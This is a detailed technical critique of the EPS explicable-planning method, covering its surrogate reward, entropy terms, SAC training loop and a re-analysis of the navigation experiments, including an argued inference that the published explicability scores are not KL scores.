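Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show why the constant matters when a task can end early. In their example, an agent on a grid receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries there. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the agent receives +1 per step and does best by avoiding the goal for as long as it can, although every comparison of equal-length segments would come out the same. Christiano and colleagues avoided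 this problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks. It could arise for a drone whose flight ends when it lands.

Comparing segments of different lengths would determine the constant in theory, but I doubt it would work with people. Each extra step multiplies the segment's probability by another factor, usually below 1. Under the formula, three seconds of ordinary flight are therefore less expected than two, and an observer is unlikely to answer that way.

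Continuous positions cause another problem, because $T_A^H$ is then a probability density and its logarithm depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres lowers it by about 4.6 per coordinate at every step. The units cancel in the KL score, because the true dynamics appear in the same formula, but they don't cancel in $u_H$ alone. The observer never sees the choice of units, so her answers can't contain information about it.

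### The missing next state

Gong and Zhang define $u_H$ through the next state $s_{t+1}$, but the network receives only the current state and the action. In general, no function of state and action alone can satisfy Proposition 1 when the observer believes that an action can have several outcomes. For example, two one-step clips might show the same forward tilt from the same position, with the drone staying on course in one and drifting in the other. If the observer thinks drift happens 5% of the time, she should pick the clip without drift in 95% of her answers. The network gets identical inputs for both clips, so it has to predict 50%.

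Longer segments help somewhat, because the next state is an input at the following step. The network can therefore learn low values for positions that usually follow a surprise, though not reliably if the drone also reaches them in ordinary ways.

The flaw matters less for policy search than for the proposition. The KL score averages over the outcomes that actually occur, so a function of state and action would be enough if it gave the right average. If the tilt actually makes the drone drift 40% of the time, the dynamics part of that average is $0.6\log 0.95 + 0.4\log 0.05 = -1.23$.

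Fitting choices doesn't produce this average, though. If the observer compares the tilt with a manoeuvre that she considers an equally likely choice with a certain outcome, the choice formula predicts that she picks the tilt about 31% of the time, and the fitted difference is −0.79. If she thought drift had a one-in-a-million chance, the correct average would be −5.5, but the fitted difference would be only −0.85. The surrogate reward can therefore greatly understate the penalty for outcomes that the observer finds almost impossible. Giving the network the next state as a third input would remove the problem, and the reward functions in Knox and colleagues' work already take this input.

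### What normalising removes

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique $u_H$ could require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible. In practice, they clip the learned values to a fixed range and normalise them. Christiano and colleagues similarly shift their rewards to an average of zero and rescale them to a constant spread, noting that the comparisons don't determine the rewards' absolute level.

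That justifies the shift but not the rescaling, because the spread reflects how sure the observer is. Doubling the sums −2 and −3 raises the predicted chance that the first segment is chosen from 0.731 to 0.881. One observer might expect a left turn with probability 0.6 and a right turn with probability 0.4, while another expects them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92 for the unsure observer, and −0.01 and −4.61 for the confident one. If both turns are equally common in the data, normalising to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives both observers the same values, +1 and −1. This removes the information that a right turn would barely surprise the unsure observer but would astonish the confident one.

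After this step, $u_H$ still ranks behaviour by how expected it is, but its values are no longer log-probabilities. The trade-off weight has to make up for the lost scale, so the same weight can have different effects for different observers.

### Inferring the reward and the beliefs separately

Gong's thesis includes a method that estimates the two unknowns separately. Gong and Zhang first published it in 2020 in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, and its purpose is to find out what a person wants when she is wrong about what the agent can do. People rate whole demonstrations instead of comparing segments. The predicted rating of a run of $n$ steps is

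$$\tilde\gamma = \gamma_{\max}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the person would expect, given her reward and her beliefs. (The $n$th root stops long runs from scoring badly just because they are long, which the sum in EPS doesn't do.) The program tries out different rewards and beliefs, works out the expected policy for each combination, predicts the ratings, and adjusts both guesses towards those that fit.

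Gong tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a simulated human who believed that the "up" and "down" actions were swapped. A version that assumed her beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of what she wanted. The error in its estimated reward was 26.72, compared with 12.17 for Gong's method. The divergence between her expected policy and the estimated one was 1.46, compared with 0.11 for Gong's method.

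In a user study, participants watched either a humanoid or a mobile robot fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain and sometimes with an umbrella. Before the demonstrations, the humanoid group thought a spill under the umbrella was more likely than the mobile-robot group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale) and cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The joint method recovered both differences from the ratings, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct got the difference in preferences backwards. With 12 valid participants per group, this is modest evidence about the direction of the differences, not their size.

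Separate estimates are useful when a belief changes. If the campus user learns that the robot is waterproof, a program with a separate model of her beliefs can update that one belief and work out what she now expects. With only $u_H$, it would have to ask her again.

Gong's method needs the true dynamics and a list of relevant features in advance, and it keeps a separate distribution for every combination of state and action, or 196 on the small grid. It also can't always distinguish the user's preferences from her beliefs about the robot. A user may expect the robot to stay under cover because she dislikes wet packages or because she thinks water will damage the robot, and both explanations can fit the same ratings. Gong concedes that the solution isn't unique and relies on prior assumptions to choose one. EPS doesn't have to choose, since both explanations lead to the same expectation.

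Gong and Zhang call joint learning possible but impractical for real-world domains. That may be a little too pessimistic. Another chapter of the thesis infers rewards and beliefs together from comparisons in tasks that include a lunar lander and simulated running robots, though the humans in those experiments were also simulated.

### Do people judge segments by their summed reward?

Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula on the assumption that people prefer the segment with more reward. Knox and colleagues think this assumption is wrong. For example, on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, one agent might take two steps towards the goal and another might take two steps away from it. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, but most people would surely prefer the one that approaches the goal.

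Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have fixed effects, this is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$. The segment that approaches the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With regret in the formula, the chance of choosing the approaching segment is 0.982.

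In a grid-world delivery task, regret predicted people's preferences between segments better than summed reward did. Rewards learned using regret also led to policies that better matched people's interests. With unlimited data, preferences based on regret provably identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while preferences based on summed reward aren't guaranteed to do so.

This criticism is less serious for EPS because $u_H$ contains the logarithm of the policy the observer expects and is not itself her reward. If she is noisily rational, that logarithm is already close to a measure of regret. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) relies on this connection to generate artificial preferences. Under soft actor-critic, the log-probability of an optimal policy's action corresponds to its *advantage*, which is the negative of its regret. In the grid example, an observer with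 $\beta = 1$ and the same alternatives at every step gives each step away from the goal a log-probability 2 lower than a step towards it. Over two steps the difference is 4, as in the regret model.

Expectedness and regret can differ when luck affects the outcome. If a drone takes a sensible route and a freak gust carries it to the landing pad, its decisions have no regret, but nobody expected the gust. The belief about the dynamics in $u_H$ should count against such a segment, provided that the network receives the next state as input. Knox and colleagues asked people what they preferred, so we can't tell from their data whether people weigh decisions and outcomes this way when they judge expectedness.

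Assmus, Zhang and Ying (*SP3O*, 2026) object that people may not know the optimal policy and so can't estimate regret. They instead add the reward in the segment to an estimate of how well the policy shown would do afterwards. Their objection is weaker when the observer is judging whether behaviour is expected, because she needs to know only what she expects, not what is optimal. But she may still judge a segment by where it seems to be heading, which isn't part of the steps she sees.

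The observer may also judge a segment by where it begins. Segments usually start in different states, and Christiano and colleagues note that this makes comparisons harder to interpret. A drone might fly in a perfectly straight line, half a kilometre off course. The observer would expect each step from that position, but she didn't expect the drone to be there. The EPS formula counts only the steps, so if she answers with the drone's location in mind, the network will wrongly learn that the flying was unexpected.

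*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a regret-like quantity is used as a reward. The exact advantage is safe to use this way because its highest value in every state is 0, so an agent can do no better than take the best action each time. A learned approximation may have positive values in some states, and an agent may then accumulate reward by going round in a loop. Shifting $u_H$ to an average of zero makes some of its values positive by design. A drone could then collect surrogate reward by circling wherever its flight looks ordinary, unless the engineered reward penalised the delay enough.

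### Trained on segments, used on steps

The observer judges whole segments, but the agent receives $u_H$ one step at a time. A sum of −4 over a sharp turn and the level flight after it could come from −4 for the turn and 0 for the level flight, or from −2 for each. Both splits fit her answer equally well. If the agent later makes the turn without the level flight, the first split penalises it twice as much as the second.

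Other comparisons can resolve this ambiguity in principle, since level flight will also appear in segments without a turn. Much of it may remain if the number of answers is limited. Taranovic and colleagues measured the effect of this ambiguity in simulated robot tasks. They trained an advantage function on segment comparisons and then updated the policy in two ways, using either the function's value for each step or its total over each segment.

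| Comparisons | Network | Success with segment totals | Success with step values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple network | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple network | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

Both methods used the same kind of learned function, so the difference comes from how they used it. Step-based updates got sharply worse as segments grew from one step to about 16. Taranovic and colleagues also checked how well each policy preserved an expert policy's ranking of segments. The average rank correlation was low for both, at 0.22 for segment-based updates and 0.05 for step-based ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

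Segments probably did better in these results than they would with some other data. Each recorded run came from a policy of roughly constant quality, so good steps tended to appear together. Taranovic and colleagues' method, PAWS, gives every step in a segment the same weight, and they expect it to do less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. A segment in which a drone flies normally for a second and then lurches is one example. Most of their preferences also came from a simulated expert, although a small test with ten human labellers on two tasks gave similar results.

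EPS can't use PAWS's remedy unchanged, because PAWS learns from a fixed set of recorded segments and has no engineered reward, whereas EPS adds $u_H$ to the engineered reward at every step while the agent explores. Summing both rewards over each segment before updating the policy might combine the two approaches, but it would lose the step-level detail of the engineered reward, which is already accurate for single steps.

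## Turning the learned reward into a policy

The drone now has an engineered reward $r_A$ and a surrogate reward $u_H$ for every step. EPS trains a policy on a weighted sum of the two. The KL score adds two entropy terms to that sum, and one of these terms is the most doubtful part of the method.

### From the KL score to a reward for each step

Gong and Zhang look for the policy with the highest value of

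$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_A(s_t,a_t)\right] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p_A^H)$$

The first part is the average task return. The second is the explicability score multiplied by the trade-off weight $\lambda$. Written out in full, the score is

$$-D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\sum_t\left[\log T_A^H + \log \pi^H - \log T_A - \log \pi\right]$$

The agent doesn't know the first two logarithms, which describe the observer's beliefs and expectations. Their sum is the definition of $u_H$, so the learned function can replace them:

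$$-D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\sum_t\left[u_H - \log T_A - \log \pi\right]$$

The other two logarithms turn into entropies. In any given state the drone chooses each action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the average of $-\log\pi$ over its choices is

$$\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t \mid s_t] = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\log\pi(a\mid s_t)$$

This is the *policy entropy*, which measures how varied the drone's choices are in that state. Similarly, the average of $-\log T_A$ over the possible next states is the *dynamics entropy* $\mathcal{H}_{T_A}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]$, which measures how unpredictable an action's result is.

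Task return and explicability are now both averages over the agent's own trajectories, so they fit under one sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\sum_t\left[\gamma^t r_A + \lambda\left(u_H + \mathcal{H}_{T_A} + \mathcal{H}_\pi\right)\right]$$

Up to here the derivation is exact, provided that $u_H$ is. The last step is an approximation. Gong and Zhang apply the discount factor to everything:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\sum_t\gamma^t\left[r_A + \lambda\left(u_H + \mathcal{H}_{T_A} + \mathcal{H}_\pi\right)\right]$$

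The KL score penalises a surprise equally whenever it happens. With discounting and $\gamma = 0.99$, a surprise at step 100 counts only 37% as much as the same surprise at the start. But discounting makes the bracket a reward that doesn't depend on the time, as standard learning algorithms require. If only the task reward were discounted, explicability would weigh 2.7 times as much against the task at step 100 as it did at take-off.

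### Policy entropy

Policy entropy is 0 if the drone always makes the same choice, 0.325 if it splits its choices 90 to 10 between two options, and 0.693 if it splits them evenly. In EPS, this term rewards the variety the observer expects. If she thinks the drone is equally likely to pass a pylon on the left or the right, both choices have the same $u_H$, and the entropy term makes an even split score higher than always passing on the left.

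The same term appears in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward plus the entropy of its policy multiplied by a *temperature* $\alpha$. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) explain that the term makes the agent explore more widily and keep using all of the actions that look equally good. They also trained a simulated humanoid five times with their algorithm and five times with a variant that had no entropy term and a deterministic policy. The variant's results differed far more from run to run. Gong and Zhang expect similar gains in robustness, but they include the term because it is part of the KL divergence.

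### Dynamics entropy

Most derivations of this kind have no dynamics entropy term. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025), for example, also starts from a divergence between trajectory distributions, but both distributions have the same dynamics, so the dynamics terms cancel. In EPS these terms remain because the observer may be wrong about the dynamics.

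On its own, the term rewards the drone for flying in turbulent air. Gong and Zhang defend this by arguing that the agent's choices matter less in noisy places, so its trajectory is more likely to match the observer's expectation even if its policy doesn't. That argument would work if the observer saw only where the drone goes, but Gong and Zhang assume that she also sees its actions, so an unexpected action counts against the drone as much in a gale as in still air.

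A better defence is that the term offsets a penalty built into $u_H$. Suppose a forward tilt makes the drone drift 40% of the time, and the observer knows this. Neither outcome surprises her, but the average logarithm of her probabilities is still −0.67 because there are two possible outcomes. The dynamics entropy is +0.67, so the two cancel. With a correct $u_H$, then, the agent gains nothing by seeking noise, because the dynamics part of the score can't rise above 0 and calm air also scores 0 if she expects calm.

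The cancellation depends on $u_H$ containing her belief about the next state, but the network in EPS doesn't receive the next state as an input. The table adds the dynamics entropy to the forward tilt's correct and fitted values, calculated as in the earlier comparison with an equally likely manoeuvre.

| Her belief about drift (really 40%) | Correct average | Plus entropy | Fitted value | Plus entropy |
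|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.01 |
| 5% | −1.23 | −0.56 | −0.79 | −0.12 |
| One in a million | −5.53 | −4.85 | −0.85 | −0.17 |

When her belief is right, the fitted function works well. When she underestimates the drift, the entropy term cancels most of a penalty that was already too small. If the fitted function captures nothing about drift because she answered too few questions about it, the tilt gets a bonus of 0.67 for being unpredictable in a way she doesn't expect.

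Normalising $u_H$ also upsets its balance with the entropy, because it rescales only $u_H$. If this halves the values, the agent gets a bonus of 0.34 per step for noise that the observer fully expects.

With continuous positions, the entropy also depends on the units. Measuring a two-dimensional position in hundredths of a grid square instead of whole squares raises the entropy by 9.2 at every step but doesn't change $u_H$, which comes from the observer's answers. With $\lambda = 2$, this adds 18.4 to the reward for each step. Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks give a penalty of only 1 per step, so an agent could earn more by delaying its arrival at the goal. The term therefore makes sense only if $u_H$ takes the next state as an input and keeps the scale and units of a log-probability, and the published method doesn't meet these conditions.

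### The best policy for two routes

The earlier two-route example illustrates the objective when $u_H$ is exact. Routes A and B have returns of 10 and 8, and expected probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The dynamics entropy is 0 because flights along the same route don't differ.

There is a known formula for the best policy under an objective of this form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents it for language models trained to earn a reward without straying far from their original behaviour, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for whole trajectories. In the notation of EPS, with $R(\tau)$ for the return,

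$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_A^H(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $R(\tau)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\lambda\log Z - \lambda\, D_{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p^*)$$

The agent can't change $Z$, so the best it can do is reduce the divergence to 0 by making its own distribution equal to $p^*$.

The best policy thus starts from the observer's expectations and shifts probability towards routes with higher returns. With $\lambda = 1$, route A gets a weight of $0.1 \times e^{10}$ and route B a weight of $0.9 \times e^{8}$, so the best policy takes A on 45% of flights and B on 55%.

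| Policy | Average return | KL score | Return + score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | −2.30 | 7.70 |
| Always B | 8 | −0.11 | 7.89 |
| A 10%, B 90% | 8.2 | 0 | 8.20 |
| A 45%, B 55% | 8.90 | −0.41 | 8.49 |

Without the entropy term, each route has a fixed value, $R + \lambda\log p_A^H$, which is 7.70 for A and 7.89 for B. The value of any mixture is an average of these two numbers, so no mixture can beat the better route, and the drone always takes B. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.91, it would always take A. With the entropy term, the proportions of A and B would shift gradually as $\lambda$ changed, instead of switching all at once.

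The version without entropy is arguably better for someone who watches a single flight, because the supposedly optimal mixture surprises her on almost half of all flights. However, the mixture earns 0.9 more return on average.

Hanni and colleagues leave out both entropy terms. They note that these terms would need their own scaling parameters, and acknowledge that without the terms the agent favours the single most expected trajectory and produces a narrower range of behaviour. The version of EPS they use for comparison also contains only $r_A + \lambda u_H$, so it isn't quite the method Gong and Zhang published.

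Dropping the dynamics entropy also has a drawback. A correct $u_H$ would still penalize the drone by 0.67 for a forward tilt whose drift the observer fully expects, and the drone would avoid turbulence that the observer expects. But this error makes the drone too cautious, which seems preferable to giving it a bonus for unpredictability that depends on the units of measurement.

The formula for $p^*$ also assumes that the agent can give each trajectory any probability. If route B sometimes has a tailwind, the formula makes the tailwind more frequent, but the drone can't control the wind. In a random environment, the agent has to look for the best policy among those it can carry out, and Gong and Zhang use Soft Actor-Critic for this.

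### The training loop

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains two kinds of neural network. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward and entropy that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each recorded step, the program moves the critic's estimate closer to

$$r + \gamma\left(Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right)$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. It then moves the actor towards choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Haarnoja and colleagues train two critics and use the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic.

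In EPS, the reward $r$ is the reshaped one. Gong and Zhang give the whole procedure as an algorithm, which runs as follows:

1. Start with an untrained policy, an untrained dynamics model, an untrained $u_H$ and an empty store of data.
2. Let the agent act with its current policy and store its runs.
3. Fit the dynamics model to all the stored runs. It is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which takes a state and an action and returns the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation of the next state.
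4. Pick several pairs of segments from the store and ask the observer which segment in each pair is more expected.
5. Refit $u_H$, a network of the same size, to her answers. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until she has seen a set number of pairs.
6. Once the store holds enough steps, compute the reshaped reward and update the policy with SAC.
7. Go back to step 2, until the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

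This loop uses the dynamics model only to compute the dynamics entropy. SAC learns from real steps and doesn't need a model of the environment. An agent trained without the dynamics entropy could therefore skip step 3.

Gong and Zhang also fit this model by minimising the squared error of its predictions one step ahead. This works for the mean of the next state but not for its spread, which is a problem because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the spread. If the error compares the predicted mean with the real next state, the spread doesn't affect it. If it uses a next state sampled from the model, the error is smallest when the spread is zero. Neither version would train the network to predict a wider spread in windier places. Maximising the likelihood of the observed next states would fit both the mean and the spread, and is no harder.

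SAC optimises the EPS objective only if its temperature $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ multiplies the policy entropy as well as $u_H$ in the derivation. In the two-route example with $\lambda = 1$, the critic's values are 7.70 for A and 7.89 for B. With $\alpha = 1$, the actor's rule gives A a probability of 45%, the same as the formula for $p^*$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it gives A only 27%. Gong and Zhang took their SAC settings from a public implementation unless they specified otherwise, and they report no temperature, so it is unclear how closely their agents followed the objective they derived.

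A badly chosen temperature can also spoil learning. Haarnoja and colleagues found SAC particularly sensitive to the size of the rewards. If the rewards are too small relative to the temperature, the policy stays almost random. If they are too large, it becomes nearly deterministic early on and settles on a poor solution. Adding $\lambda u_H$ changes the size of the rewards, so the temperature may need retuning for each new value of $\lambda$. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem for ordinary tasks by adjusting the temperature $\alpha$ automatically until the policy has a chosen amount of entropy. That would make EPS easier to train, but the chosen entropy would then determine how varied the agent's behaviour is, instead of the observer's expectations.

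Finally, SAC usually represents the policy as a Gaussian over continuous actions. A Gaussian has one peak, so it can't make steering left and steering right of the pylon both likely without also making it likely that the drone steers straight into it. In practice the drone will probably settle on one side. The objective rewards variety that this kind of policy can't always produce, but an observer who watches only one flight won't notice the lack of it.

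### Training on expectations alone

A designer could also ignore the engineered reward and train the policy only on $u_H$. This amounts to the preference method of Christiano and colleagues with a different question for the raters. Gong and Zhang compare EPS with this method, among others.

In the battery example from the beginning, such an agent would struggle to learn the task. The observer thinks the air is still, so nearly every second of the straight flight looks right to her and earns a high surrogate reward. Then the battery runs out. She didn't expect that, and $u_H$ could in principle give this moment a very low value, since the remaining charge is part of the state. But that value would have to outweigh all the earlier rewards, and the agent would have to connect it to a choice of route made much earlier. The engineered reward penalises every unit of battery used and gives a bonus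 for arriving, so an agent that has both rewards can learn the task directly.

### Multiplying two policies

*Policy shaping* keeps both sources of information but combines them at a later stage. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, developed it for trainers who label an agent's actions "right" or "wrong". Their program works out how likely each action is to be the best one, given the labels and the trainer's reliability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and several actions can be optimal, the probability that it is optimal is

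$$\frac{C^\Delta}{C^\Delta + (1-C)^\Delta}$$

A trainer who is right 80% of the time and has given an action two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones makes it 94% likely to be optimal. The version used in their experiments adds the assumption that each state has only one best action. These probabilities form a feedback policy $\pi_F$, while the agent learns a second policy $\pi_R$ from the task reward. It then acts on their product:

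$$\pi \propto \pi_R \times \pi_F$$

Multiplication is the correct way to combine two independent sources of evidence about the same fact, in this case which action is best. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the best action and only sometimes fails to communicate it. Under that assumption, the method did well in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer who labelled every action correctly. In Frogger, it improved on learning without feedback by 0.45 on their scale, compared with 0.11 for a method that added the feedback to the reward, as EPS does. When the trainer labelled only about a tenth of the actions, still correctly, the method improved by 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the best of the three rival methods. But when the trainer labelled every action and only 55% of the labels were correct, the improvement was a negligible 0.02.

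An observer who doesn't know about the wind breaks that assumption. Her answers are good evidence of what she expects, but not necessarily of which action is best. For their comparison, Gong and Zhang trained one policy on the task reward and another on the expectation comparisons, and multiplied the two policies at every step.

Gong and Zhang use a small calculation to show that multiplying the two policies can cancel out strong, opposite preferences. Suppose the task policy gives two actions the probabilities (0.1, 0.9) and the observer's policy gives them (0.9, 0.1). Both products are 0.09, so after normalising, the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, just as it would if neither policy favoured either action. Probabilities of (0.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.01) would give the same result.

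Information about how much a choice matters can also be lost. In Griffith and colleagues' method, 0.9 means that an action is 90% likely to be the best, but it doesn't show whether the other action would score one point lower or a hundred.

However, the calculation alone doesn't prove that EPS is better. The formula for $p^*$ also multiplies two factors, the observer's probabilities and $e^{R/\lambda}$. If the returns of two actions made $e^{R/\lambda}$ proportional to (0.1, 0.9), EPS with its entropy terms would also give (0.5, 0.5). Gong and Zhang add that the product is the same for any $\lambda$, but this is true only if the weight doesn't enter the product. Squaring the observer's probabilities before multiplying would count her policy twice and give (0.9, 0.1). Their appendix acknowledges that policy shaping could use a similar weighting factor.

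The main advantage of EPS over the product policy appears in tasks that take many steps. Suppose a drone is in the middle of a corridor, with one exit three steps to the east and another three steps to the west. The task policy favours east at every point, and the observer's policy favours west just as strongly. The product policy therefore moves east or west with equal probability at each step, so the drone wavers and needs nine steps on average to get out, instead of three. Either original policy would have gone straight to an exit, and neither was trained to take the wavering into account. In EPS, the critic estimates the value of what the agent will actually do under the combined reward. The extra steps lower that value, so the agent can learn to pick one exit and keep going.

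## What the navigation and driving experiments found

Gong and Zhang tested EPS on four simulated navigation tasks and one simulated driving task. For the navigation tasks, they invented an observer and specified her beliefs, so they knew exactly what she expected. For the driving task, they recruited people and asked them what they expected.

### Four courses with a pit, ice and sand

The four navigation domains each fit on a seven-by-seven-unit square. At each step, the agent chooses a speed and a direction, and random noise slightly alters the move. According to Gong and Zhang's appendix, the agent gains 100 points at the goal, loses 100 in the pit and loses 1 for each step. It also gets a reward based on how much closer each move brings it to the goal.

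| Domain | Layout | The truth | What the observer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start and goal in the two upper corners, with a pit on the course | Moves are equally reliable everywhere | Moves are erratic near the pit, so the agent may well fall in |
| 2 | The same, but with the pit one square lower, so there is a way past it on either side | As in domain 1 | As in domain 1 |
| 3 | Goal in the lower right corner; an icy path along the top with a pit at its end, and a sandy path down the left | The agent is good on ice and easily gets stuck in sand | The agent slips on ice, may fall into the pit, and crosses sand with ease |
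| 4 | As in domain 3 | The agent is good on ice and slow on sand, but can cross it | As in domain 3 |

The observer's reward function is the same as the designer's in all four domains. Gong and Zhang consider this a harmless simplification, because $u_H$ can absorb a difference in rewards as well as a difference in beliefs. A program answers the comparison questions according to the observer's model. This makes the test favourable to the method, because people can get tired, misunderstand the question, or answer with what they would like instead of what they expect.

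Gong and Zhang compared EPS with three other agents. The *task-only* agent uses Soft Actor-Critic with only the engineered reward, the *preference-only* agent is trained on $u_H$ alone, and the *policy-shaping* agent multiplies the two policies.

The experiments don't compare EPS with Soft Actor-Critic trained on $r_A + \lambda u_H$ without the dynamics entropy, so we can't tell whether the dynamics entropy helped, hurt or made no difference. An ordinary agent could use both sources of information, because EPS turns the human comparisons into a reward. This removes the difference in formats that Gong and Zhang give as the reason the task-only and preference-only agents couldn't use both.

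### Which way the agents went

In domains 1 and 2, the task-only agent takes the shortest path to the goal, while the EPS agent detours around the pit. Gong and Zhang present this detour as a new behaviour, different from both the optimal path and the one the observer expects.

In domains 3 and 4, the agent has to choose between two separate paths, one icy and one sandy. The observer has the same beliefs in both domains, so she expects the sandy path each time. In domain 3, the EPS agent takes the icy path because it would probably get stuck in the sand and lose far more task reward than it could gain in explicability. In domain 4, sand only slows it down, so it takes the sandy path and accepts a slightly lower return. The task-only agent takes the icy path in both domains.

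The method was meant to produce this behaviour, but the behaviour is also partly a result of tuning. Gong and Zhang set the trade-off weight $\lambda$ by hand for each domain, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out the differences between the methods, and they don't give the individual values. Differences within such a narrow range probably can't explain the reversal between domains 3 and 4, where getting stuck is so damaging, but they may have affected the detours in domains 1 and 2.

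As a control, they also trained EPS with an observer who had no false beliefs. EPS then behaved like the task-only agent in all four domains. The two agents' returns were similar throughout training, with EPS perhaps slightly ahead. Since the detours disappeared along with the false beliefs, the beliefs are the likely cause, rather than the entropy terms or errors in the learned reward, which could also have pushed the agent off the shortest path.

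Gong and Zhang suggest that EPS learned a little faster in the control because $u_H$ was a useful guide. An observer who understands the course expects sensible moves, so her expectations can help the agent before it has found the goal.

### Returns and published scores

The table gives Gong and Zhang's averages over 100 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Domain | Agent | Return | Explicability score |
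|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EPS | 95.53 (1.88) | 94.87 (1.95) |
| 1 | Task-only | 97.46 (1.53) | 92.57 (1.48) |
| 1 | Preference-only | 74.51 (29.92) | 73.01 (28.75) |
| 1 | Policy shaping | 93.91 (3.55) | 89.17 (4.82) |
| 2 | EPS | 94.07 (2.43) | 92.10 (2.44) |
| 2 | Task-only | 95.65 (1.98) | 91.00 (3.15) |
| 2 | Preference-only | 23.28 (43.71) | 20.94 (43.97) |
| 2 | Policy shaping | 95.55 (3.17) | 90.66 (3.94) |
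| 3 | EPS | 96.80 (1.16) | 94.72 (1.43) |
| 3 | Task-only | 94.47 (2.77) | 91.88 (3.32) |
| 3 | Preference-only | −50.76 (56.49) | −50.79 (56.44) |
| 3 | Policy shaping | −178.76 (63.88) | −181.46 (63.87) |
| 4 | EPS | 92.37 (1.80) | 92.17 (1.86) |
| 4 | Task-only | 93.27 (2.03) | 90.77 (2.44) |
| 4 | Preference-only | 26.52 (49.02) | 26.49 (49.03) |
| 4 | Policy shaping | 90.11 (14.79) | 90.11 (16.63) |

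EPS gives up very little task return. Its average is 1.93 points below the task-only agent's in domain 1, 1.58 below in domain 2 and 0.90 below in domain 4. In domain 3 it is 2.33 points higher. A perfectly trained task-only agent would not score below EPS, because it maximises only return (apart from its own entropy bonus). Either the task-only agent had not found the best policy or $u_H$ helped EPS to learn a better one.

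The standard deviations also show that the observer's fear of the pit was unfounded. The task-only agent's standard deviation was 1.53 in domain 1 and 1.98 in domain 2. One fall in 100 runs would cost 100 points and raise it to about 10, so the agent almost certainly never fell into the pit.

The preference-only agent performed poorly in every domain, which Gong and Zhang attribute to the delay between an action and its consequences. Policy shaping did well in three domains, and its return in domain 2 was higher than EPS's. It failed in domain 3, where it got stuck because the task policy and the observer's policy conflict.

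These standard deviations all describe variation between runs. Gong and Zhang don't say how many agents they trained with each method, and two agents trained the same way can end up with different policies. With 100 runs per average, differences of one or two points between these particular policies are probably real, but they may not hold for newly trained agents.

### The published scores are not KL scores

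Gong and Zhang conclude that EPS had the highest explicability score in every domain. They say they calculated the scores from the KL formula, using the beliefs they had given the observer. But a KL score can't be higher than 0, and most of the numbers in the table are around 90. Averaging a finite number of runs can give a score slightly above 0 by chance, but that doesn't explain scores around 90.

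The scores are also suspiciously close to the returns. In all 16 cases the score equals the return or is at most 4.89 points below it, while the returns range from −178.76 to 97.46. Most of the standard deviations are nearly the same too, such as 56.49 and 56.44 for the preference-only agent in domain 3. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if the score measured only how well the behaviour matched the observer's expectations.

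The likeliest explanation is that the published score is the return plus the KL score, perhaps with the KL score multiplied by $\lambda$. That sum is the objective EPS tries to maximise. This is an inference from the table, and the paper does not confirm it. If it is correct, subtracting the return leaves the explicability part:

| Domain | EPS | Task-only | Preference-only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
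| 1 | −0.66 | −4.89 | −1.50 | −4.74 |
| 2 | −1.97 | −4.65 | −2.34 | −4.89 |
| 3 | −2.08 | −2.59 | −0.03 | −2.70 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −2.50 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

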